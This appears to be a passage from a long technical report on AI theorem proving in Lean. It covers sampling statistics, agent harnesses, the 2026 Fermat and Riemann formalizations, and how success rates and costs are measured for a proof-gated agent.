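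The 2025 scores are out of date. *Numina Fuse* (2026) records that several systems on the PutnamBench leaderboard had solved all 672 problems by 30 September 2026. Moalla and colleagues left out MiniF2F because modern models solve nearly all of it, and they regard PutnamBench as mainly a test of efficiency.

Small specialised provers have improved much less on the harder benchmark. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its open 32-billion-parameter model solves 93.0% of MiniF2F but only 93 of the 672 Putnam problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, solves 598 of them in h1 at about $1.08 per problem. The comparison is unequal because the Pythagoras model makes separate attempts without receiving Lean's errors. Even so, a developer choosing a proposer in late 2026 would probably start with a general-purpose model.

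High scores may also overstate how well a prover handles unfamiliar statements. Leang and colleagues altered the MiniF2F problems, for instance by rewording or generalising them, and every prover they tested did worse. The models may have partly memorised the originals, though some of the altered problems may just be harder.

### What repeated sampling buys

If a model proves a theorem with probability p in each independent attempt, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

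1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | k = 32 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 27.5% | practically 100% |
| p = 0.00001 | 0.03% | 7.9% |

Sampling works very well for the first theorem, but for the second, an agent would need about 69,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success and about 230,000 for a 90% chance.

A benchmark mixes theorems of both kinds. Imagine 100 theorems, of which 60 have p = 0.3, 30 have p = 0.01 and 10 have p = 0.00001. On average, one attempt at each theorem proves 18, 32 attempts prove 68, and 1,024 attempts prove 90. Increasing the attempts to 8,192 adds less than one more. After 1,024 attempts, the model has already proved the theorems it can prove reasonably often, and the rest need far more than eight times as many attempts.

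Goedel-Prover-V2 follows this pattern on MiniF2F. Without self-correction, the 32-billion-parameter model scores 88.1% with 32 attempts, 91.8% with 1,024 and 92.2% with 8,192. The first increase adds about nine problems and the second adds one. But gains can level off at different points on different benchmarks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 Putnam problems with 32 attempts, 33 with 128 and 49 with 1,024, a steady gain of about five problems per doubling. It still had over 600 problems left, and at each budget some of them were evidently only slightly too hard.

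Failed attempts are also very weak evidence about whether a proof exists. If p = 0.00001, the model will fail 8,192 times in a row with probability 92%. If the theorem is false or unprovable, the model will always fail. Such a series of failures is almost equally likely in both cases, so unless a proof-gated agent also found a disproof, it could not tell whether it needed a larger budget, stronger axioms or a different action.

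Repairing a proof can work much better than repeatedly starting over because each attempt can use what earlier ones revealed. Requena and colleagues gave several general-purpose models 20 independent attempts at each of 100 Putnam problems, and each model solved only about 5%. They also built a simple agent that returns Lean's errors to the model, keeps notes on earlier attempts and searches Mathlib. Using Claude Opus 4.5 with a larger reasoning allowance, the agent solved 54.7% of the whole benchmark with one run of at most 50 rounds per problem. Returning the errors contributed more to the improvement than any other change.

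Lean's errors let the model keep the parts of a proof that work, so it need not get every step right in a single attempt. Seed-Prover needed 8,192 separate attempts to prove one problem from the 2022 IMO. With repair, it succeeded using the equivalent of 64 to 256 attempts. But the errors only show where a proof breaks, and a model with a hopeless plan may keep fixing details without getting closer to a proof.

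Starting afresh is then useful, but the best balance depends on the problem and the budget. Moalla and colleagues compared one long attempt with several separate attempts on five research problems posed by Erdős. One long attempt per problem had a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures, while three separate attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate. With larger budgets, separate attempts had higher success rates.

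### Whether reinforcement learning makes more theorems provable

Reinforcement learning might only raise p for theorems that the model could already prove with enough attempts, or it might also let the model prove theorems that no realistic amount of sampling would have solved. The boundary is blurry because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. Both kinds of progress enlarge the set of actions that a proof-gated agent with a fixed budget can prove good, but the first kind stops helping once the agent can sample extensively.

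One sign of the first kind is that the success rate rises for a single attempt but not for many. Lin and colleagues saw this late in training, when the rate for one attempt went up while the rate for 32 attempts went down. Suppose a model proves one theorem with probability 0.2 in each attempt and another with probability 0.05, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.005. The average chance of proving a theorem in one attempt rises from 12.5% to 30%, but the average chance of proving it within 32 attempts falls from 90% to 57%. The model has become better at the kind of proof it already produced most often and now rarely produces others.

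Lin and colleagues countered this by averaging the model's parameters from before and after training, which restored some variety. They also found that, over several stages of reinforcement learning, the score with 32 attempts levelled off for proofs written in one go but kept rising with self-correction. They think the difference arose because the model had seen few good examples of repair beforehand. Leang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought only modest gains to a model already trained on about 800,000 checked examples.

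A newer method, from *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), gives the model more information about each failure by using Lean's feedback on single tactics as well as on the whole proof. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the first error onwards score −0.1, because everything after an error builds on a broken proof. The method then subtracts the share of valid proofs in the group. If a quarter of the proofs are valid, a tactic in a valid proof gets 0.75, a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.30, and a tactic at or after the error gets −0.35. The model therefore still learns to avoid sound steps in failed proofs, almost as strongly as faulty ones. The method adds these values to the advantage of the whole proof, but only at the first token of each tactic,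 which usually names the tactic and so determines the kind of step.

Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters. With 64 attempts, the better of the two solved 56.7% of MiniF2F before the extra training, 57.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 59.2% after training with both kinds of feedback, which is about three problems more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook exercises, all three versions solved about 19%. Feedback on tactics alone gave almost no improvement on MiniF2F, perhaps because a model can write many sound steps that never complete a proof. They tried only 32 and 64 attempts, so we cannot tell from their results whether the method makes new theorems provable or just reduces the number of attempts needed.

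AlphaProof is still the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make new theorems provable, because its earlier versions could not match the final network even with extra search. It practised on millions of statements, many of them easier than its targets. A model cannot learn from a proof it never finds, but it can learn from a subgoal or a simpler variant and then use the same idea on the original theorem. The choice of new statements probably matters more than the exact form of the reward. An agent's developers would need a similar supply of practice problems about the agent's own actions, which benchmarks of competition mathematics do not provide.

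## Splitting a large theorem among agents: the Fermat and Riemann proofs

General-purpose language models overtook the specialised provers without any training aimed specifically at Lean proofs. Requena and colleagues recall that these models wrote Lean poorly a few years ago, and developers often had to train a model for the purpose. Such a model can go out of date quickly because new versions of Lean and Mathlib appear often. By 2026 the best general-purpose models wrote Lean well enough to need only a harness, which returns Lean's errors and can split a theorem into lemmas for many copies of the model to prove separately.

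Anthropic's Claude models have since written Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so that task was to write out a known argument in full detail, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### What each part of a harness adds

Requena and colleagues built their agent one part at a time. Apart from showing the model Lean's errors, adding a memory helped most, because a model that sees only its latest attempt tends to repeat older mistakes. With short notes that it rewrote after each attempt, the model proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than with a full record of its last five attempts, and its results varied half as much from run to run. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped less. The model's most common mistakes were misnaming and misusing Mathlib theorems, and memory and search together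 cut the naming errors by 53%.

The gain can be very large outside competition problems. On LeanCat, a collection of statements from category theory, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 12% on its own with four attempts at each, and 59% inside the agent with up to 50 rounds of revision.

A harness also widens the differences between models. On their own, the models did about equally badly on the Putnam problems, but inside the agent the Claude models solved about three times as many as Google's Gemini models. Much of the Gemini models' trouble came from writing for older versions of Lean and Mathlib. Faulty import lines caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models.

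More elaborate systems don't always perform much better. Hilbert, which repeatedly breaks statements into smaller ones, solved 55.9% of PutnamBench with about 1.9 billion tokens per problem. The simple agent solved almost as many problems with 4.2 million tokens each. The two systems run on different models, so harness design may explain only part of this difference.

### Revising the plan as well as the proof

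A Putnam problem fits in one file, but a theorem that needs dozens of lemmas produces a long history of code and errors. Models recall details less reliably as their input grows, and they follow instructions less reliably when given many at once. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) addresses both problems by storing the proof plan outside the model and giving each model call one small job.

The plan is a list of statements, each with a sketch of its proof and the earlier statements it needs. A planning agent may edit the plan, a Lean agent writes code, and check agents answer single yes-or-no questions. The system then works through the list:

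1. The Lean agent tries to prove the next open statement, using Lean's errors to repair its code.
2. If the code compiles without gaps, a check agent judges whether it still proves the statement in the plan. If it does, the system moves on.
3. If the Lean agent gets stuck, one check agent judges whether the statement is true, and another judges whether to split it into smaller ones.
4. If a statement turns out to be false, altered or too large, the planning agent revises the plan. The system reopens everything that depended on the change and starts again from the top.

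One of the test theorems, by William Burnside, concerns groups of permutations. The first plan had six statements: the theorem and five prerequisites. The Lean agent proved four of the prerequisites. For the fifth, it wrote code that compiled but proved something weaker, so the planning agent restored the statement and added a lemma to cover what was missing. That lemma was too hard, so the planning agent split it. Later, a check agent found that another lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The plan grew to 12 statements, then 21, then 32, before the Lean agent proved them all.

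The check agents are language models and can make mistakes. These mistakes only waste effort, because the system accepts a finished proof only if it has no gaps and the Lean statement of the final theorem is unchanged.

MerLean-Prover, running on Claude Opus 4.7, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in 789 minutes, 235 of them on a single problem. Two other systems, Axiom and Numina-Lean-Agent, had also solved all 12, in 2,577 and 3,889 minutes. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 11 and Aristotle 10. Again, the systems use different models, so the times do not isolate the effect of the plan.

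Li and colleagues also ran their harness with smaller models on four theorems of graduate-exam difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved all four, more slowly than Opus, while Claude Haiku 4.5 proved only the two short ones. Haiku needed nine statements for one of these, compared with three for Opus. Haiku's tokens cost a fifteenth as much, but its longer plan used so many more that its proof cost $26.24, compared with $13.53 for Opus. A weak proposer may therefore use more of the agent's budget than a strong one, even when it finds a proof.

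Luck also affects how long a proof takes. In eight runs on the Banach–Stone theorem, a result about spaces of continuous functions, the final plan had 16 statements on average, and a run took just under four hours. In a separate run, the plan grew to 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. Li and colleagues suspect the planning agent chose a route for which Mathlib has few useful lemmas.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

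Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in a 129-page paper. The paper leaves out steps that experts can fill in and cites a large literature. Lean needs every step, and Mathlib lacked most of the theory.

People therefore expected a Lean proof to take years. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to write one, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he received £1 million over five years. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

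The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project, and according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they duplicated each other's work. About 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from their code. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators had built at Columbia University.

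Prove2Me stores a shared graph in which every node is a theorem stated in Lean. An agent can split a theorem into smaller ones and prove that they imply the original before anyone has proved them. Other agents look up the open nodes and choose one. Once agents have proved everything below a node, the platform marks that node as proved. On the last evening, an agent proved the final open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

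The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent can use a theorem without compiling its proof, and agents do not have to edit the same files. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find results that others have already stated.

Checking each result separately, which helped Seed-Prover with its lemmas, is essential at this scale. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Even if an agent had a 99.9% chance of proving each one correctly on the first try, a single text containing all of them would be free of errors about once in 7 trillion attempts. With separate checks, only about 30 theorems would need a second try.

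The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in all, including some that the final proof does not use, and wrote about 6 billion tokens:

6,000,000,000 ÷ 30,300 ≈ 198,000 tokens per theorem

This average includes planning, reviewing and failed attempts, but not the text that the agents read. Many of the theorems are substantial. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, counts about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files, or 18 for each theorem. With these included, the agents wrote roughly 11,000 tokens per statement proved. Requena and colleagues' agent used 4.2 million tokens per Putnam problem, of which up to 30%, or about 1.2 million, were output. That agent ran on an older model, but the comparison suggests that the typical step towards Fermat's Last Theorem was no harder than a competition problem, and that the difficulty lay in finding 30,000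 steps that fit together.

The agents were bad at estimating how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. The plan also allowed weeks for a step that an agent completed on the tenth day in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because one of the agent's earlier proofs already contained the hard part. A proof-gated agent must decide when to give up on a target theorem and take its fallback action, and estimates this poor would sometimes make it give up far too early.

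False statements were a constant risk because agents could waste effort trying to prove them. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove it, a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

The only mathematics or Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another public one. In his Xena post, Buzzard writes that the proof follows the early literature faithfully and that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from it. He finds the proof exciting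 as a sign that machines can now formalize thousands of pages of published mathematics in days.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The lead divided up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database and used Git to manage their code. Each agent had its own virtual machine because a shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents.

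| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | an internal model, comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The second team finished in about a ninth of the time, used a third of the tokens, and wrote a proof a seventh as long. But it started with much more material. Its agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), each with a one-line description. They also received the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

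Forty-seven lemmas are a tiny part of a proof with 29,511 theorems, although Anthropic may have chosen particularly useful ones. The milestones and definitions probably saved more work. The first team had to work out how to express each idea in Lean and which large statements would lead to the goal, and it sometimes wrote false ones. The second team knew from the start that its milestones were suitable, and it had a newer model. The rerun shows that a general-purpose harness can replace Prove2Me once somebody has laid out the main stages, but not how much of the saving came from the larger team.

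The second team used about 1,100 tokens for each line of its shorter final proof, while the first team used about 460. The second team therefore either thought more about each line or discarded more of what it wrote.

Smaller projects no longer need resources on this scale. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

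### Finding a new proof: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood trivial ones, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, along with proofs of the corresponding statements for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The proof came only as Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

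*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) outlines where the argument comes from. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a similar statement for curves over finite number systems. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, uses polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a very long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

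The chain leads to an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), this bound is the one hard estimate in the proof, and the remaining steps use well-understood arguments. A zero to the right of the critical line would contradict the bound, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

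Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. By his own account, he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards the analogous situation for the real problem. Claude then went far beyond him, into parts of number theory he did not know well. The work took about six weeks, from early October to mid-November. Maier reports that two days after the release nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

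Some new results need less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* article reporting that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, in contrast to Alpöge's long collaboration.

The Fermat agents were formalizing a published proof, so they knew that its main stages were true and together proved the theorem. Someone looking for a new proof starts without this knowledge. Lean is less helpful to them because it can confirm that a lemma is true, but not whether it helps prove the theorem. It can still help correct a mistaken idea early, and Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs this way in research, much as it uses numerical experiments.

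A proof-gated agent would have to find its own proofs, as a researcher does, because nobody will have published a proof that a particular action is better than the fallback. Most of the theorems it needs should take far less invention than the Riemann hypothesis. But success at formalizing textbooks, however fast, is weak evidence that an agent could prove these theorems.

### The first proof may be far longer than necessary

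Alpöge's proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. On 25 November, five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed every check that Rubinstein ran on it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sernau's group also wrote a more readable version with about 300,000 lines.

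Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers tried to shorten the original proof by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. They could remove only about 8% of the code, and what remained never compiled. Sernau's team instead shortened the proof by rewriting it. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original, or about a million lines, and the rest developed theories it relied on, many of them missing from Mathlib. The compact version of the whole proof is less than a tenth as long as that final argument alone, so the rewrite must have shortened the final argument as well as the background theory.

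Agents that stop at the first valid proof have little reason to make it short. They may prove the same fact several times in slightly different forms, or use a longer argument because a more useful lemma does not exist yet. Once the proof is complete, it is much easier to see which theories it needs and how general they must be.

These cases weaken a common reason for thinking a theorem is out of reach, which is the length of its proof. An exhaustive search has too many candidate proofs to manage after about a dozen characters, yet Claude has produced valid proofs with more than 10 million lines. An agent's designers therefore shouldn't assume a theorem is hopeless because its proof would have to cover thousands of pages of theory. They also shouldn't assume the theorem requires a proof as long as the first one found. That length is only an upper limit, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was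 more than 200 times too high. A theorem whose shortest proof is astronomically long remains out of reach, but neither Fermat's Last Theorem nor the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be one.

Length also affects whether an agent can use a proof it already has. Jay reports that the original Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact version takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores, if Mathlib is already compiled. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the compact version, with six different proof checkers, took five hours. A proof-gated agent that allowed ten hours for compiling and checking would have had to take its fallback action if the proposer offered the original, but could have accepted the compact version. Shortening a proof can therefore narrow the provability gap without any new theorem. But Sernau's team started from a complete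 proof, and an agent would have to spend the compute to produce the long version before it could shorten it.

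## How often provers succeed on statements not chosen for them

The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and of the Riemann hypothesis in November show what machine provers can do at their best. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results of this kind as an existence proof, which leaves open how common they are. The designer of a proof-gated agent has to know this, because the agent needs proofs of whatever target theorems come up.

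The choice of problems can greatly change a success rate. The h1 harness, for example, reached 82.5% on five Erdős problems. Moalla and colleagues had started with six that AlphaProof Nexus had already settled, but left one out of the cost comparison because every attempt on it exceeded Lean's time limits. AlphaProof Nexus had tried all 353 Erdős statements available in one large Lean collection. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), it settled nine of them, or 2.5%.

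### Three ways to overstate a success rate

Benchmark statements are usually known to be provable. The organisers of lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, for example, ask for hard problems that are usually not open, preferably with a published informal solution. This is sensible for comparing provers, since any failure is then due to the prover. A proof-gated agent can't assume that its target theorems are provable. If a prover succeeds on 90% of provable statements, but only 40% of the agent's target theorems are provable, the agent gets a proof 36% of the time.

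Developers choose which results on open problems to report. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." Ten solved problems might come from 20 attempts or from 2,000. Public registers have the same weakness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 132 records of human-AI collaboration on 116 problems in a wiki about AI work on Erdős's problems. The wiki is useful for looking up results, but it depends on what people decide to enter and gives no success rate.

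Developers who report an average cost per proof often count only the attempts that produced a proof. An agent has to pay for the failed attempts too, because it cannot tell beforehand which ones will fail.

### Theorems that people have already proved

Provers improved quickly in 2026 on statements with known proofs. In March, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on problems from graduate exams and textbooks, and the best model proved 33.5% of them. By the end of October, four models had proved every problem in the current version of the benchmark, Vals AI's *ProofBench*.

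*FormalQualBench* is a collection of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. In May 2026 MerLean-Prover proved ten of them, nine within four hours each and the other in four hours and 40 minutes. A rival harness, OpenGauss, proved eight, Aristotle six, and general coding agents such as Claude Code three to five. On the four theorems for which Li and colleagues give both costs, OpenGauss spent $56 in total and MerLean-Prover $213. The benchmark's creators expected systems to approach a full score within a few months.

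The lean-eval leaderboard also shows rapid progress. Seed-Prover led an early snapshot with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Prover led a later one with 264. The organisers add problems over time, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. The leaderboard lists only solutions that participants submit, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

*SorryDB* (2026) collects unfinished proofs from real Lean projects. When a programmer marks a missing proof with "sorry", the database can record the exact goal, the version of the code and the date the gap appeared. In one project, Carleson, the number of gaps jumped each time people added a section without its proofs, then fell gradually as they filled them in. These goals are probably closer to an agent's routine needs than exam questions are, because nobody wrote them to test a prover. Still, the people who wrote them expected to be able to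 prove them, and in the Carleson project they eventually did.

Mathematicians have also begun to formalize their own papers with AI. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that he had taken about ten hours of Lean classes when he and a colleague started in February 2026. Within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers. The work was then far from trivial and the code was extremely poor, but Taylor writes that both had improved dramatically by November. More than a dozen people in his research community have now formalized papers. One of them, who had never used Lean before March, has produced several million lines of code. Taylor does not count his colleagues' failed attempts, so his account is good evidence of progress but gives no success rate.

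A harness called LeanMarathon formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), the prover Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

In these projects the prover could follow a written proof. The First Proof project withholds that help by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have not published. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems of the first round. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and on seven of the ten problems expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade. These proofs were in ordinary language, so a proof-gated agent would still have had to formalize them.

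### Conjectures that nobody had settled

Open conjectures resemble an agent's situation more closely, because no one knows in advance whether a proof exists. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database. A model could settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. With a budget of up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%, GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had previously settled 44, or 9%. With up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100.

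Some of the conjectures were false. A Claude model found that one of them, by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, fails at n = 550,172, and proved this in Lean.

These conjectures may be the closest available match for the ordinary target theorems of a proof-gated agent. Most had probably received little attention, and they vary a good deal in difficulty. But the sample favours the provers in two ways that would not apply to a target theorem about a robot's surroundings. Another model, Gemini, picked the conjectures from a pool of 2,649, partly because they looked like good candidates for automated proof. Most also concern whole numbers and elementary operations, which Mathlib covers well.

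Provers do much worse on problems that mathematicians have worked on seriously. AlphaProof Nexus tried 353 Erdős statements and settled nine. The statements came from a public repository of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. The nine belong to seven numbered problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

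They also ran a more demanding test on a fixed list of 68 conjectures. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

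With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68, proving three and disproving two. One disproof answered a question Erdős raised in 1931 about how tightly one can pack whole numbers into an interval if every subset must have a different sum.

These benchmarks count disproofs as successes. But a disproof is less useful than a proof to an agent that must prove an action is good before taking it, because a disproof rules out one action without justifying another.

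### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and a harder set of problems could explain the fall.

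This result is extraordinary because Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems. The 372 solved problems include 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Most of the solutions are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples.

OpenAI published much more about the successes than about the failures. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what the company disclosed about its methods: ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues found prompts only for the ten results with summaries. None of this explains what went wrong on the other 3,600 or so problems. The model may have found nothing, a flawed proof, or a partial result too small to publish. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge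 its closed model* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot repeat the attempts, because they have no access to the model.

Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. If that share applies to the 372 problems, at most about 4% of the 4,000 have a proof that a proof-gated agent could use. The figure may rise because OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some were finished.

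The papers without Lean code carry a risk of error. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper.

### The price of failed attempts

The table compares the average cost of a successful attempt with the cost per success when the failures are included.

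| Prover and problems | Settled | Average successful attempt | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerLean-Prover on FormalQualBench | 10 of 23 | $118 | about $430 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open | 147 of 492 | $10 | up to about $130 |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 2 of 68 | $233 | about $10,000 |
| OpenAI's internal model on its own list | 372 of about 4,000 | 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro |

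Adamczewski and Bloom report the $10,000 figure. The other figures in the last column are estimates. They assume that MerLean-Prover's failed attempts ran for four hours at the same hourly cost as its successes, that every failure on OEIS Open cost the full $50, and that OpenAI's failures used as much computing as its successes.

Including failed attempts multiplies the cost per success by about four on FormalQualBench and by more than 40 on the Erdős problems. The rarer success is, the more the average cost of a successful attempt understates the cost of getting one. Adamczewski and Bloom's extra attempts were even more expensive. They spent over $220,000 in all to settle five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

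Agents settle more conjectures with larger budgets, but with steeply diminishing returns. On OEIS Open, each tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear plateau at $200. If this trend continued, an agent would have to spend up to $2,000 on each conjecture to settle just over half of them.

### Why searches fail

Some searches fail because a project grows too large for the agents to manage, as in the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. Shared records of open and finished lemmas largely solved this problem, which shrank more than any other in 2026.

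Another obstacle is that Mathlib lacks some standard results. A model may find a correct argument that relies on them, and then it has to prove them in Lean first. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than formalizing the argument itself, so their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability. The problem is now much less serious with a large budget, since the Fermat agents wrote most of the theory they needed in 11 days. An agent with $300 for each theorem cannot do that, but it would benefit whenever somebody else added the theory to a library.

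A prover can also follow a wrong plan. Harnesses have become good at detecting when a lemma is false or too hard and revising the plan, where a proof is already known. They have made much less progress on open conjectures. Adamczewski gave models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult and, in a separate test, a harness with helper agents, a memory and a to-do list. Neither raised the success rate on OEIS Open. This suggests that the models probably lacked the right idea, or had not searched long enough to find it, rather than lacking published knowledge or better organisation.

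Running out of budget is the most common recorded ending for failed attempts. All 66 of GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts on FrontierMath Erdős ended this way. But this is weak evidence of why an attempt failed, because a prover with a hopeless plan and one that is a single lemma short will both keep working until the money runs out. Time limits inside Lean can have the same effect, as they did on the problem h1 never solved. Newer models get further for the same money. Claude Opus 4.8 settled more than three times as many OEIS conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost per success, although its underlying model was only about three months newer. Each further gain in the success rate still requires a much larger budget.

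### What a failed search shows

A prover may fail to find a proof simply because it is too weak. Four models failed to settle Erdős problem 74, about infinite graphs in which every small part is almost two-colourable. GPT-6 Astra then disproved the conjecture in all six of its attempts, once for only $47.

Luck also affects which conjectures get proved. GPT-6 Astra proved two other conjectures in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of success was one in three per attempt, it would fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. By this rough estimate, for every two such conjectures it proved, it probably missed about one that was no harder for it.

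Longer searches cannot remove the doubt in general. A program that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if it exists, but to conclude that none exists, it would need a length beyond which it could safely stop. If a program could calculate such a length for any statement, it could decide whether the statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability for every statement in theories strong enough to describe computation, which include ZFC and Lean's logic.

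Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a statement has no proof. Disproving it is enough if the theory is consistent. A statement may also be independent of the axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation has a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours the plane needs if no two points one unit apart may share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, though which one may depend on the axioms one accepts.

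When its proof-search budget runs out, a proof-gated agent should take its fallback action but treat the target theorem as undecided. If the same choice comes up later, the agent can retry the proof with a better prover.

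## Writing the formal statement: autoformalization and its errors

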